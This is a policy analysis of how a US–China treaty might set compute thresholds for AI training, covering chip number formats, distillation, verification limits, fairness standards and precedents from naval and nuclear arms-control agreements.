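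One possible correction is to multiply each operation by its bit length, as total processing performance does for speed. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations at 16 bits would then allow 2 × 10²⁶ at 8 bits. This is too generous if an 8-bit operation contributes nearly as much to the finished model as a 16-bit one, because a developer who trained at 8 bits would get almost twice the useful work. Owners of B300s and 950DTs could benefit, but owners of 910Cs could not, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make more 910Cs than 950DTs in 2026. Counting every operation equally is fairer to the mixed Chinese fleet because it encourages everyone to train at 16 bits, which all of these chips support.

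A plain count of operations still leaves outside estimates ambiguous. Vladimir Nesov, replying on the forum LessWrong to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 8 bits, but revised this to a smaller run at 16 bits after Kaplan's disclosure. The new estimate implies about half as much hardware but about a quarter as many operations, because each chip performs half as many operations per second at 16 bits. The ambiguity grows with Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, which Nesov estimates is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, compared with the usual two times.

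### Operations that the total leaves out

The parties would also have to agree which operations count as part of a training run. In a post written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI explains that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on later stages of training and on help from other models.

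Some of those later stages add a lot of capability with little computation. OpenAI probably made o1 by training GPT-4o further in reasoning, which Epoch AI estimates took less than a tenth of the computation used in GPT-4o's pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent, partly because o1 also spends longer on each answer. Two training runs with the same total number of operations can therefore produce very different models, depending on how the developer divides the operations between stages.

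Distillation is harder to account for. A small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and the usual count includes only the student's training. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, raises a similar problem. Producing it took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU's rules count the computation used to produce synthetic data, but President Biden's executive order on AI did not.

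Counting only the student's training operations favours whichever side has access to the best teacher models. American companies own most of these models and can distil them. A Chinese developer could also train on an American model's answers and declare only its own operations. Adding the teacher's training to the student's total would correct this omission, but the Chinese developer would then have to declare a figure that only the American company knows. The parties could more easily count the operations used to generate the teacher's answers for the student and leave out the teacher's own training, but this would still undercount distilled models on both sides.

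### Limits on speed

A speed limit differs from a limit on training operations because running a cluster for longer doesn't make it faster. Anthony Aguirre's proposal would prohibit clusters faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 8-bit precision, that is the combined peak speed of about 22,000 B300s or 97,000 Ascend 950DTs.

With equal peak speeds, the two sides also get similar warning times. At 40 and 30 per cent utilisation, the American cluster would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days and the Chinese one in 39. The American developer would still train a third faster, which a cap on peak speed cannot correct, but the 10-day gap is far smaller than the one between 6 and 37 days. A country worried about its rival's head start should therefore prefer a speed limit to a limit on total training operations.

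A cap on processing speed also needs to specify the number format. A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s allows 44,000 B300s if the rule measures speed at 16 bits, but only 7,400 if it measures speed at 4 bits. For the 950DT, the limit falls by a smaller proportion, from 182,000 chips to 50,000.

A speed limit also effectively limits total training compute, since few developers will train one model for years. At 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation, a year of training yields 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to Aguirre's separate ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose the same ceiling but a speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At that speed and the same utilisation, a developer would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the ceiling would rarely matter.

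The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses cluster size in a similar way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they work, calculates that the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would take 730 days to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. That figure assumes the chips run at peak speed at 16 bits, or at half their peak speed at 8 bits. At a more realistic 40 per cent of peak, they would need five years at 16 bits or two and a half at 8 bits. MIRI considers even two years unprecedentedly long and thinks someone might detect the project in that time.

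At present, a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would mostly restrict American sites. Measured at 16 bits, SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about eleven times the capped speed, while Huawei's Horinger campus is a fifth below the cap. Huawei plans to build much larger systems than Horinger. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* gives Huawei's figures for an Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which would have more than 520,000 950DT chips and a total of 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 8 bits. One such cluster would use more 950DTs than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so for now the chip shortage limits Huawei more than the cap would.

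By the time negotiators finish a treaty, a cap on computing capacity could require the owners of the largest data centres to give up far more than when talks began. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the trend continues, a cap that matches the record when talks begin will be about a tenth of the record two years later.

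### Whom each level restrains

A ceiling restrains only developers who would otherwise exceed it. Companies in both countries publish little about their training runs, so the proposed levels are hard to compare with actual runs, but the hardware needed to reach each level gives a rough guide. The table assumes 90 days of training at 8 bits, with 40 per cent utilisation for the B300s and 30 per cent for the 950DTs.

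| Ceiling | B300s needed | Ascend 950DTs needed | Training runs for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 71 | 420 | DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are above |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 710 | 4,200 | DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are below |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,100 | 42,000 | most Claude models released in 2026 are below |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 71,000 | 420,000 | Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model is above |

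The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop frontier training in both countries. MIRI estimates that training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, and that a run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars. It chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, and because developers learn a system's capabilities only after training it. One reader of MIRI's explanation warned that governments may reject a ceiling so far below the thresholds in existing laws.

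A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would restrain far fewer developers than its size suggests. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that many of the 2026 models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that some models below that line had advanced the frontier. backslashN notes that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training, so the company didn't get under the line by leaving out the later stages.

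Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have recently improved capability more than extra computation has. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it didn't limit its own pace of research. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A ceiling on single runs would leave most of that research unrestricted, and the country with more chips can do more of it.

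Nesov points out that "most" allows for larger runs for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. He supposes that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore have blocked the strongest Claude models of 2026 while permitting most of the others. The block would not have lasted long, since Nesov estimates that methods developed in 2026 make training about three times as efficient, which would bring a model as good as Fable 5 down to roughly 10²⁶ FLOP.

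There is less evidence for Chinese developers. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, and later models have probably taken more compute to train. At the training speed that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate, 50,000 950DTs would need about 200 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP is near the limit of what a large Chinese cluster could do with domestic chips, so it would restrict Chinese developers little.

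The two countries' positions differ most at a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching that total in 90 days would take more 950DTs than Huawei can make in 2026, but fewer B300s than the American reference cluster contains. Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next large model until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that the run will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If so, the ceiling would soon restrain an American company but remain out of reach for a Chinese developer with only Huawei chips. Imports could change that quickly. About 160,000 H200s, roughly a quarter of the stock waiting in Hong Kong, could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

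A ceiling restrains neither side if it is higher than any training run that either plans. It may still be easy to agree to, and it could become a real limit later if training runs grow. But better algorithms let developers get more from each permitted operation. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and believes the recent rate is faster. At the estimated rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two years would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

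These improvements can also make an equal limit on total operations favour one country. If American developers have better algorithms and keep them secret, they will get a more capable model from the same number of operations, and the limit will preserve their lead. If a shortage of chips leads Chinese developers to learn to train with fewer operations, they could have the advantage instead. Converting chips into a common unit wouldn't correct either imbalance, because both sides would already be using the same number of operations.

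Legislators face pressure both to raise and to lower compute thresholds. Computation is getting cheaper, so more developers will cross any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning estimated in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make models below the threshold more capable. California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵, according to 机器之心.

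Raising the threshold makes sense if its purpose is to select a few models for review. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using it only as a first filter before evaluations and risk assessments, and they expect regulators to update it. An international ceiling needs a number that continues to separate dangerous training runs from safe ones. Kaplan's figures suggest that 10²⁶ FLOP is already too high to hold AI capabilities at the 2026 frontier.

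### Inferring a total from outside

Satellites cannot observe a training run's total FLOP, so an outside observer has to estimate it from the number and type of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run. The total is the product of these factors, so errors in estimating them multiply too. A 100-megawatt site that spent 90 days on one training run would reach about 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it contained B300s and 1.3 × 10²⁶ if it contained 950DTs. The observer would also need to know that the site had spent the whole period training one model rather than running a series of experiments or serving customers.

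A state that can't inspect its rival would enforce a limit on operations by watching chips and power, so the limit would become as unequal as those measures are. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, an American developer needs about 14 megawatts of B300s, just above the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. A Chinese developer with 950DTs needs about 79 megawatts. If the American developer took 180 days, 7 megawatts would be enough, and the site might escape notice. At 10²⁵ FLOP, sites in both countries would be too small to detect reliably.

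Inspectors with access to the site could do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten list methods including cryptographic proofs of what a cluster computed and rerunning declared work to check that it gives the declared result. Both methods can expose a false declaration, but only after the run, and they don't help with a cluster that its owner never declares.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a thorough search couldn't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Training at 8 bits with 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100e would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. backslashN calls Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user concludes that a pause couldn't last as long as its designers assumed, because secret projects would be easier to run. Nesov replies that it depends on how much computation dangerous capabilities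 need. If they first appear well above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden cluster of that size would need years to reach them, unless its owners also found better algorithms.

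## What would make a threshold fair between unequal rivals

A threshold could be fair in at least four senses. It could set the same compute limit for both countries, leave them with the same capability, require the same proportional sacrifice from each, or make neither less secure. When one country has more efficient chips than the other, these standards lead to different limits, and each government has reasons to prefer some standards to others.

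In *Fairness Issues in Negotiation*, Cecilia Albin (1992) observes that when several norms could apply, each party often chooses the one that suits it. She cites studies in which stronger parties favoured shares in proportion to contributions, while weaker ones favoured equal shares. But she thinks fairness is more than a pretext, because appeals to it would have no tactical value if nobody cared about it.

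### Four standards applied to two clusters

Suppose the United States has the reference cluster of 100,000 B300s, China has the reference cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950DTs, and the two governments agree to halve the clusters' combined computing power. At 8-bit precision, the US cluster is equivalent to about 227,000 H100e and the Chinese cluster to about 52,000. Half of the total is about 140,000 H100e, and the standards differ in how they divide it between the two countries.

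| Standard | Limit | American cluster | Chinese cluster | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of chips | 50,000 chips each | 114,000 H100e | 26,000 H100e | China: the American cluster is still 4.4 times as powerful |
| Same capability | 70,000 H100e each | 70,000 H100e | 70,000 H100e | United States: it gives up 69 per cent, while China may expand by 34 per cent |
| Same proportional sacrifice | half of present computing power | 114,000 H100e | 26,000 H100e | China: the cut preserves the American lead |
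| No loss of security | depends on how fast each side could detect and answer cheating | no fixed number | no fixed number | both: each would dispute the other's estimate of the risk |

The chip limit and the proportional cut give the same result here only because both clusters start with 100,000 chips. If the American cluster had 200,000, a proportional cut would leave it with twice as many chips as the Chinese one, and China would prefer an equal number.

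Albin thinks equality appeals to negotiators because people seldom question the grounds for it, but negotiators still have to agree on what should be equal. She describes a "no-envy" test, under which a division is fair if neither side would prefer the other's share. A limit of 50,000 chips each passes if a share is only the number of chips allowed, but fails if it includes the chips themselves, because China would rather have 50,000 B300s than 50,000 950DTs.

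Equal computing power only approximates equal capability, because the two sides may differ in algorithms and software. Extra computing power also brings diminishing returns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, an American cluster 4.4 times as powerful as a Chinese one would produce progress about 2.1 times as fast.

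A proportional cut may also cause unequal hardship. At the utilisation assumed earlier, halving both clusters would lengthen a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP from 6.4 days to 13 in the United States and from 37 days to 74 in China. An American developer would hardly notice a week's delay, but a Chinese developer would lose more than a month.

For the security standard, what matters is how long each country would have to respond if the other cheated. Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Capability runs from 0, for AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower secretly keeps working while the leader stays paused, its monthly progress is:

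progress = own research + 0.106 × capability gap

The second term represents knowledge that spreads from the leader. The gap starts at 0.058, so at first the follower gains about 0.0062 a month from the leader's knowledge and 0.0014 from its own research. At that combined rate it would catch up in under eight months. Gan calculates 12 months because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

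A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, which costs money. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile when the warning time falls below 6.9 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. On these numbers, a ceiling that gave both countries equal computing power would fail the security test from the start, unless monitoring became cheaper.

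The countries in Gan's model also keep adding chips during the pause, which shortens the warning time until, after 18.9 months, cooperation fails. That is much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. A ceiling on hardware would slow the decline in warning time, but a ceiling on training operations alone would let both sides keep adding chips.

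China also needs warning time. Gan assumes that a leader who cheated would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage, but the real figure could be shorter if the leader kept 4.4 times as much computing power. These inputs are all illustrative, not estimates for the two countries. But they show why the security standard doesn't lead to equal limits, since giving the follower more computing power makes it safer from the leader but gives the leader less warning if the follower cheats.

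### Low ceilings, freezes and chip counts

A low ceiling that is the same for both countries takes the most computing power from the leader. At 20,000 H100e each, the American cluster would lose 91 per cent of its computing power and the Chinese cluster 62 per cent, leaving the two equal. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

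The United States gives up less under a threshold if its lead would have disappeared anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American leads in AI don't last. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, yet DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 at a small fraction of the training cost. This is good evidence that a lead in chips doesn't guarantee a lead in models, but weaker evidence about the next few years, when Epoch AI expects the hardware gap to grow.

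A freeze at present levels would let both countries keep all their chips, but the United States would keep its lead and China would give up its chance to catch up. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

How much a freeze on computing power would disadvantage China depends on what would happen without one. If Epoch AI's forecasts of a growing hardware gap are right, a freeze would leave China closer to the United States than no agreement would. A Chinese government that trusted its own industry would reject those forecasts, and a freeze would prevent Huawei from proving them wrong.

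A freeze on the number of chips would be worse for China than a freeze on computing power, because American developers could replace their B300 chips with much faster Rubin chips. Cameron (2025) describes scholars who accuse Washington of seeking a similar advantage in the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s by trying to limit the number of Soviet weapons while leaving its own technology unrestricted.

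Albin describes another standard, "equal excess", that falls between a freeze and full equality. Each party receives the value of its best alternative to an agreement, plus half of the remaining gain. The alternative here is an unrestrained race. The United States would enter that race with more computing power, so the standard would let it keep some of its lead. To apply this standard, the two governments would first have to agree on how such a race would end, and they probably wouldn't.

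### The case for compensating China

Under a limit on chips or power, the United States would benefit from an inefficiency in China that it helped to cause. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) concludes that the export controls raised the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China by restricting access to the best chips. Washington would be asking China to accept a limit on the number of its chips after pushing it towards weaker ones. Albin's work supports the complaint that this would be unfair. She argues that a compromise between two opening positions is fair only if both were reasonable to begin with.

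Another argument for adjusting the limit is that the danger depends on what a cluster can train. A cluster of 100,000 950DTs is less than a quarter as fast as one of 100,000 B300s, so a limit that counts the chips equally restricts the less dangerous cluster as tightly as the more dangerous one. Converting chips to H100e corrects this measurement error, and would be just as necessary if Huawei's chips were slow because of its own mistakes.

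This second argument supports only equal computing power, which is 70,000 H100e each in the example. Only the argument about blame could justify a larger allowance for China, such as one to make up for Huawei's weaker software.

China's government is partly responsible for the handicap, because it has not approved large-scale imports of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. At 8 bits, an H200 is 1.9 times as fast as a 950DT, and a B300 is 2.3 times as fast as an H200. Beijing could close the first gap by admitting H200s, to the extent that supply allows, but American rules prevent it from closing the second. By May, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told Congress that Chinese policy was impeding sales, according to The Washington Times. McGuire considers Beijing's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic".

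But Beijing has reason to distrust American supply. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US rules, but Washington banned its export in April 2025, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. Washington later decided to license it again. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the controls "turbocharged" a drive for self-reliance. As late as December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* found American policy still undecided between deals with China and strict enforcement. A country that may lose its foreign chips at any time can reasonably choose slower domestic ones. Beijing's refusal therefore weakens the argument from blame but does not defeat it.

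### The case against compensation

The US government justified the controls by citing China's military use of advanced computers. If that was a good reason, the United States did China no wrong and owes it nothing. Critics reply that the aim was much broader. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The Cairo Review adds that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military.

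Neither reply shows that the security concern was unfounded, since an army can use a model that a civilian company trained. The better answer is that even a justified handicap doesn't make a chip count an accurate measure of danger. A verified treaty would also address some of the concern, because inspectors could check what Chinese clusters were training.

Compensation might also reward the country that the controls were designed to hold back. McGuire argues that computing power is the only element of AI in which the United States has a significant advantage, and that China equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Equal computing power would therefore remove the American advantage while China kept its own. This is a strong objection to the claim that equal limits in H100e give both sides the same capability. It matters less if the limits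 are meant to keep both sides below a dangerous level, since a low enough limit would do that whichever country had better engineers.

Albin lists retribution among the norms that negotiators use, under which a party that has broken the rules receives less. American negotiators could point to smuggled Nvidia chips and to the nearly three million Ascend dies that, according to McGuire, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC illicitly made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. China could answer that it never agreed to those rules.

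China could also fill an allowance meant for weak chips with strong ones. A Chinese site allowed 440 megawatts, to match 100 megawatts of B300s in the United States, could install smuggled B300s and have 4.4 times the computing power of its rival. Setting conversion factors by chip type solves this for a limit in H100e, as long as inspectors can see the chips. A larger power allowance is hard to defend because it is safe only with the inspections that a power limit was meant to avoid.

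Negotiators could also combine several standards. Albin describes how the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals froze emissions for a few years and then required cuts in proportion to each country's past emissions. The protocol also gave developing countries a ten-year exemption, money and technical help. In the example, the American cluster could shrink from 227,000 H100e to 70,000 over several years, while the Chinese one stayed at 52,000 until the end of that period and could then grow to 70,000. China wouldn't be permanently second, and the United States would keep a lead while both sides tested the inspections. The risk is that Washington would have more and more reason to leave the agreement as its lead shrank.

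### Why equal and round numbers attract agreement

The four proposals compared earlier all set their ceilings on training compute at powers of ten. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explains the appeal of such numbers. Both sides in a negotiation would often rather concede a little than fail to agree, so each needs a point at which it can expect the other to stop conceding. Equal shares, round numbers and precedents work because they stand out. A party that has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm, but if it retreats to 49 the other side will expect it to keep going. Schelling warns that the result may be merely "conspicuous" and not especially fair.

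Negotiations over an openly asymmetric threshold have no obvious stopping point. If the United States offered China 4.4 chips for every American one, China could ask for 6.7 by comparing the chips at 4-bit precision, and the United States could reply with 2 by comparing their memory bandwidth. A common unit makes agreement easier because a ceiling of 100,000 H100e each is equal and round, even though it allows China far more chips. The parties would then argue about conversion factors, which attract less public attention than a treaty that gives one country four times as many chips.

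Schelling thinks that much of the skill in negotiating often lies in framing the problem before formal talks begin. If the two governments start by discussing how many chips each may have, equal chip counts will look natural. If they start with H100e, the same counts will look like an American advantage. He adds that a party that dislikes the obvious outcome can introduce so many definitions that no outcome is obvious any more. A government could easily do this with the B300's three number formats.

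Schelling based much of his argument on simple experiments and informal observation. Later, *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* noted that an equal split may stand out, but so may the agreement with the largest total payoff. Troitskiy (2019) finds traces of such focal points in the numbers that arms control negotiators chose, but cautions against exaggerating their importance. The parties often disagree about the principle, and once they settle it, they tend to agree on the numbers fairly easily. That suggests the United States and China would have more trouble agreeing on what to equalise than choosing between 80,000 and 100,000 H100e.

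### Fairness and legitimacy

Political philosophers distinguish a rule's fairness, which depends on whether it divides benefits and burdens properly, from its legitimacy, which depends on whether those it binds have reason to accept it, even if they would have preferred another rule. A ceiling of 70,000 H100e for each country might be fair, but China would have little reason to feel bound by it if the United States had announced it alone. A treaty that left the United States with twice as much computing power as China might be unfair and still legitimate if China had helped to write it, could veto changes and received something valuable in return.

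Albin calls fairness one element of acceptability. Governments also ask whether they can monitor an agreement, defend it at home and revise it when circumstances change. The US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that AI rules would burden Americans more, because China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while preventing others from enforcing its obligations. If that is right, the same limit would restrain the United States more than China. This is a good reason to insist on inspections, but not to prefer a chip count to a limit in H100e, since China could cheat on either.

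*Bargaining over Weapons* examined ten bilateral and ten multilateral arms control negotiations and found that fair procedures were strongly associated with effective results in the bilateral cases but not in the multilateral ones. This is encouraging for talks between two countries, although five of the bilateral cases account for most of the effect.

A country can sign an agreement under pressure without accepting it as legitimate. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. China would have a reason to comply while the threat lasted, but it might abandon the agreement once it could withstand the pressure. Some people in Beijing are already suspicious of American models of arms control. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls mentioning US-Soviet nuclear coordination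 to a counterpart there, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Triggers that one state declares alone

A state can declare a trigger without its rival's consent, so fairness may seem irrelevant. Deterrence works if the rival believes that the state will respond and that the harm from the response will outweigh the project's benefits. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on this belief and would not require either country to think the trigger was fair.

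Fairness matters more once a country has crossed the line, because that country then decides how to react to sabotage. If China considers a cluster of 100,000 H100e an ordinary data centre it has every right to build, it may treat American sabotage as an unprovoked attack and retaliate. If it had accepted the line, it would be more likely to see the sabotage as an expected consequence of crossing it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on limited attacks not escalating, so this difference in China's reaction could determine whether the arrangement prevents or causes a war.

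A threshold also looks less like a safety rule if the state that declares it has already crossed it. At least three American sites exceed 100,000 H100e. If Washington set its threshold there and Beijing adopted the same one, Beijing could claim grounds to act against all three immediately. A threshold of 1.2 million H100e, just above the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, would spare every existing American site. A Chinese developer would need about 2.3 million 950DTs to reach it, roughly seven times the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so an American company would probably cross it first. To restrain China now, Washington would have to set a lower threshold for China than for itself, and Beijing would have good reason to see that as an attempt to protect the American lead.

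Even a fair threshold wouldn't remove the fear that leads a state to set one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that states have an incentive to start a preventive war if they believe that human-level AI would let a rival dominate them. The incentive is stronger if the rival can't credibly promise not to use its AI that way. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced American chips, if it thought American companies were close to such a system. China could therefore respond to American progress without having declared a threshold.

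The follower can also use a threat to open negotiations. In a scenario by Scher and Thiergart, the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues. The two countries then agree on monitoring that applies mostly to the United States, since China has little computing power to monitor. China may also receive access to older American models or a share of the economic gains. The agreement would be very unequal, but each side would have a reason to accept it.

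A treaty between the United States and China could still be a unilateral trigger for every other country. Scher and colleagues propose that its members use diplomacy and sanctions against outsiders who try to build superintelligence, and then, if necessary, disrupt the work by other means. They hope to persuade most countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country that refused could still face enforcement of a limit it had no part in setting, even if that limit was fair to both the United States and China.

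## Unequal limits in earlier arms agreements

Rival states have accepted unequal limits before, usually because the disadvantaged side got something else in return or expected to do worse without a deal. Under the 1922 and 1972 agreements, the country with the lower limit came to resent it, even though it had advantages that the limit didn't count. Most of the agreements also gave their members an incentive to improve whatever the limit didn't count.

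| Agreement | What it counted | Limits | What undid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | tons of battleships and battlecruisers | 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | missile launchers | about 1,710 American, 2,358 Soviet | it expired in 1977, after Congress had asked for equal limits |
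| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | centrifuges of one model | 5,060 enriching uranium | the United States left in 2018 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | land-based missiles of medium range | zero for both | the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of violations |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | tanks, artillery and three other kinds of weapon | equal for both alliances, such as 20,000 tanks each | Russia left in 2023 and NATO members suspended it |

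### Battleship tonnage in 1922

After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued their large wartime shipbuilding programmes, and Britain had to build too. All three governments found the race expensive, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and fix their capital-ship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

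The treaty had to define how ships would be weighed, because a ship weighs much more with full fuel tanks than with empty ones. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), uses "standard displacement", the weight of the complete ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores, but without fuel or spare water for the boilers. Fuel for crossing an ocean therefore didn't count against a navy's allowance. The treaty also fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds, so France's 221,170 metric tons of existing ships counted as about 217,700. Ships already in service kept their national ratings, and standard displacement applied only to ships finished later.

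The 5:5:3 ratio applied to replacement ships. In the meantime, Britain could keep 558,950 tons, the United States 525,850 and Japan 301,320, so Japan started with only 57 per cent of the American total. Many of the British ships were becoming obsolete, so Britain's extra tonnage was worth less than it looked.

Japan wanted to be allowed 70 per cent of American naval strength, because its navy calculated that it needed at least that share of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific, close to its own bases. The American navy had made much the same estimate, so it wanted Japan to have less. The two navies agreed on how to measure a fleet and on what the measurement implied. A better unit could not have settled their disagreement, which was over which of them should feel secure.

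The compromise also covered naval bases. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, the record of an American meeting in 1936, Pell quotes minutes in which Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, asked Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, how he could justify 60 per cent to the Japanese public. Kato suggested that the United States stop strengthening its bases at Guam, in the Philippines and in Hawaii. Hughes would consider this only if Japan accepted the whole package. Article XIX of the treaty then barred new bases and fortifications on many American, British and Japanese islands in the Pacific, though it exempted Hawaii. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted it to scrap.

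Without strong bases in the western Pacific, an American fleet would have had to fight far from home. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the bargain left Japan dominant there despite its smaller fleet. The United States probably gave up little in the bargain. At the 1936 meeting, Admiral William Standley pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them.

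Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty. In a statement published in Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*, its Foreign Office complained that the "inferior ratio" harmed national prestige and asked for a common upper limit instead. Japan's ambassador offered to scrap half the Japanese navy if Britain and the United States accepted a common limit. Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied in the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) that countries should have equal security but did not need equal armaments, because their defensive needs differed.

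Japan sought parity for military reasons as well as prestige. Both navies estimated that equal fleets would let Japan win a war near its own waters. Japan's occupation of Manchuria had also already damaged the political settlement that accompanied the ratio. But in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, Grew (1934) described a demand for parity "in principle if not in fact". He observed that the Japanese press insisted the navy needed parity to defend the country, while boasting that it could easily beat the American navy. The actual gap between the fleets was smaller than the treaty ratio implied because the United States had not built all the ships it was allowed. Japanese nationalists resented the lower limit even where it put Japan at little military disadvantage.

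### Missile launchers in 1972

In 1972 the country with better technology accepted the smaller number. The SALT I Interim Agreement, a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. A launcher was a silo for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a launch tube on a submarine. Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these figures:

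| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Total at the start | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Maximum submarine tubes | 710 | 950 |

Either country could reach its maximum number of submarine missile launchers only by dismantling older launchers. The OSD Historical Office's official Pentagon history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, gives the American maximum as 744, but the protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists sets it at 710.

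The Soviet Union therefore had 38 per cent more launchers, but the agreement did not cover bombers or warheads, and the United States had more of both. The United States had 576 bombers in 1969, according to the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016). The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* estimated that the Soviet Union had 195 heavy bombers and tankers in October 1972.

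The United States was also fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. According to American briefing notes from 1972, held by the National Security Archive, this would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman missile force from about 1,100 to 2,100 with no new launchers. The notes give the American lead in warheads as a reason for rejecting equal launcher numbers.

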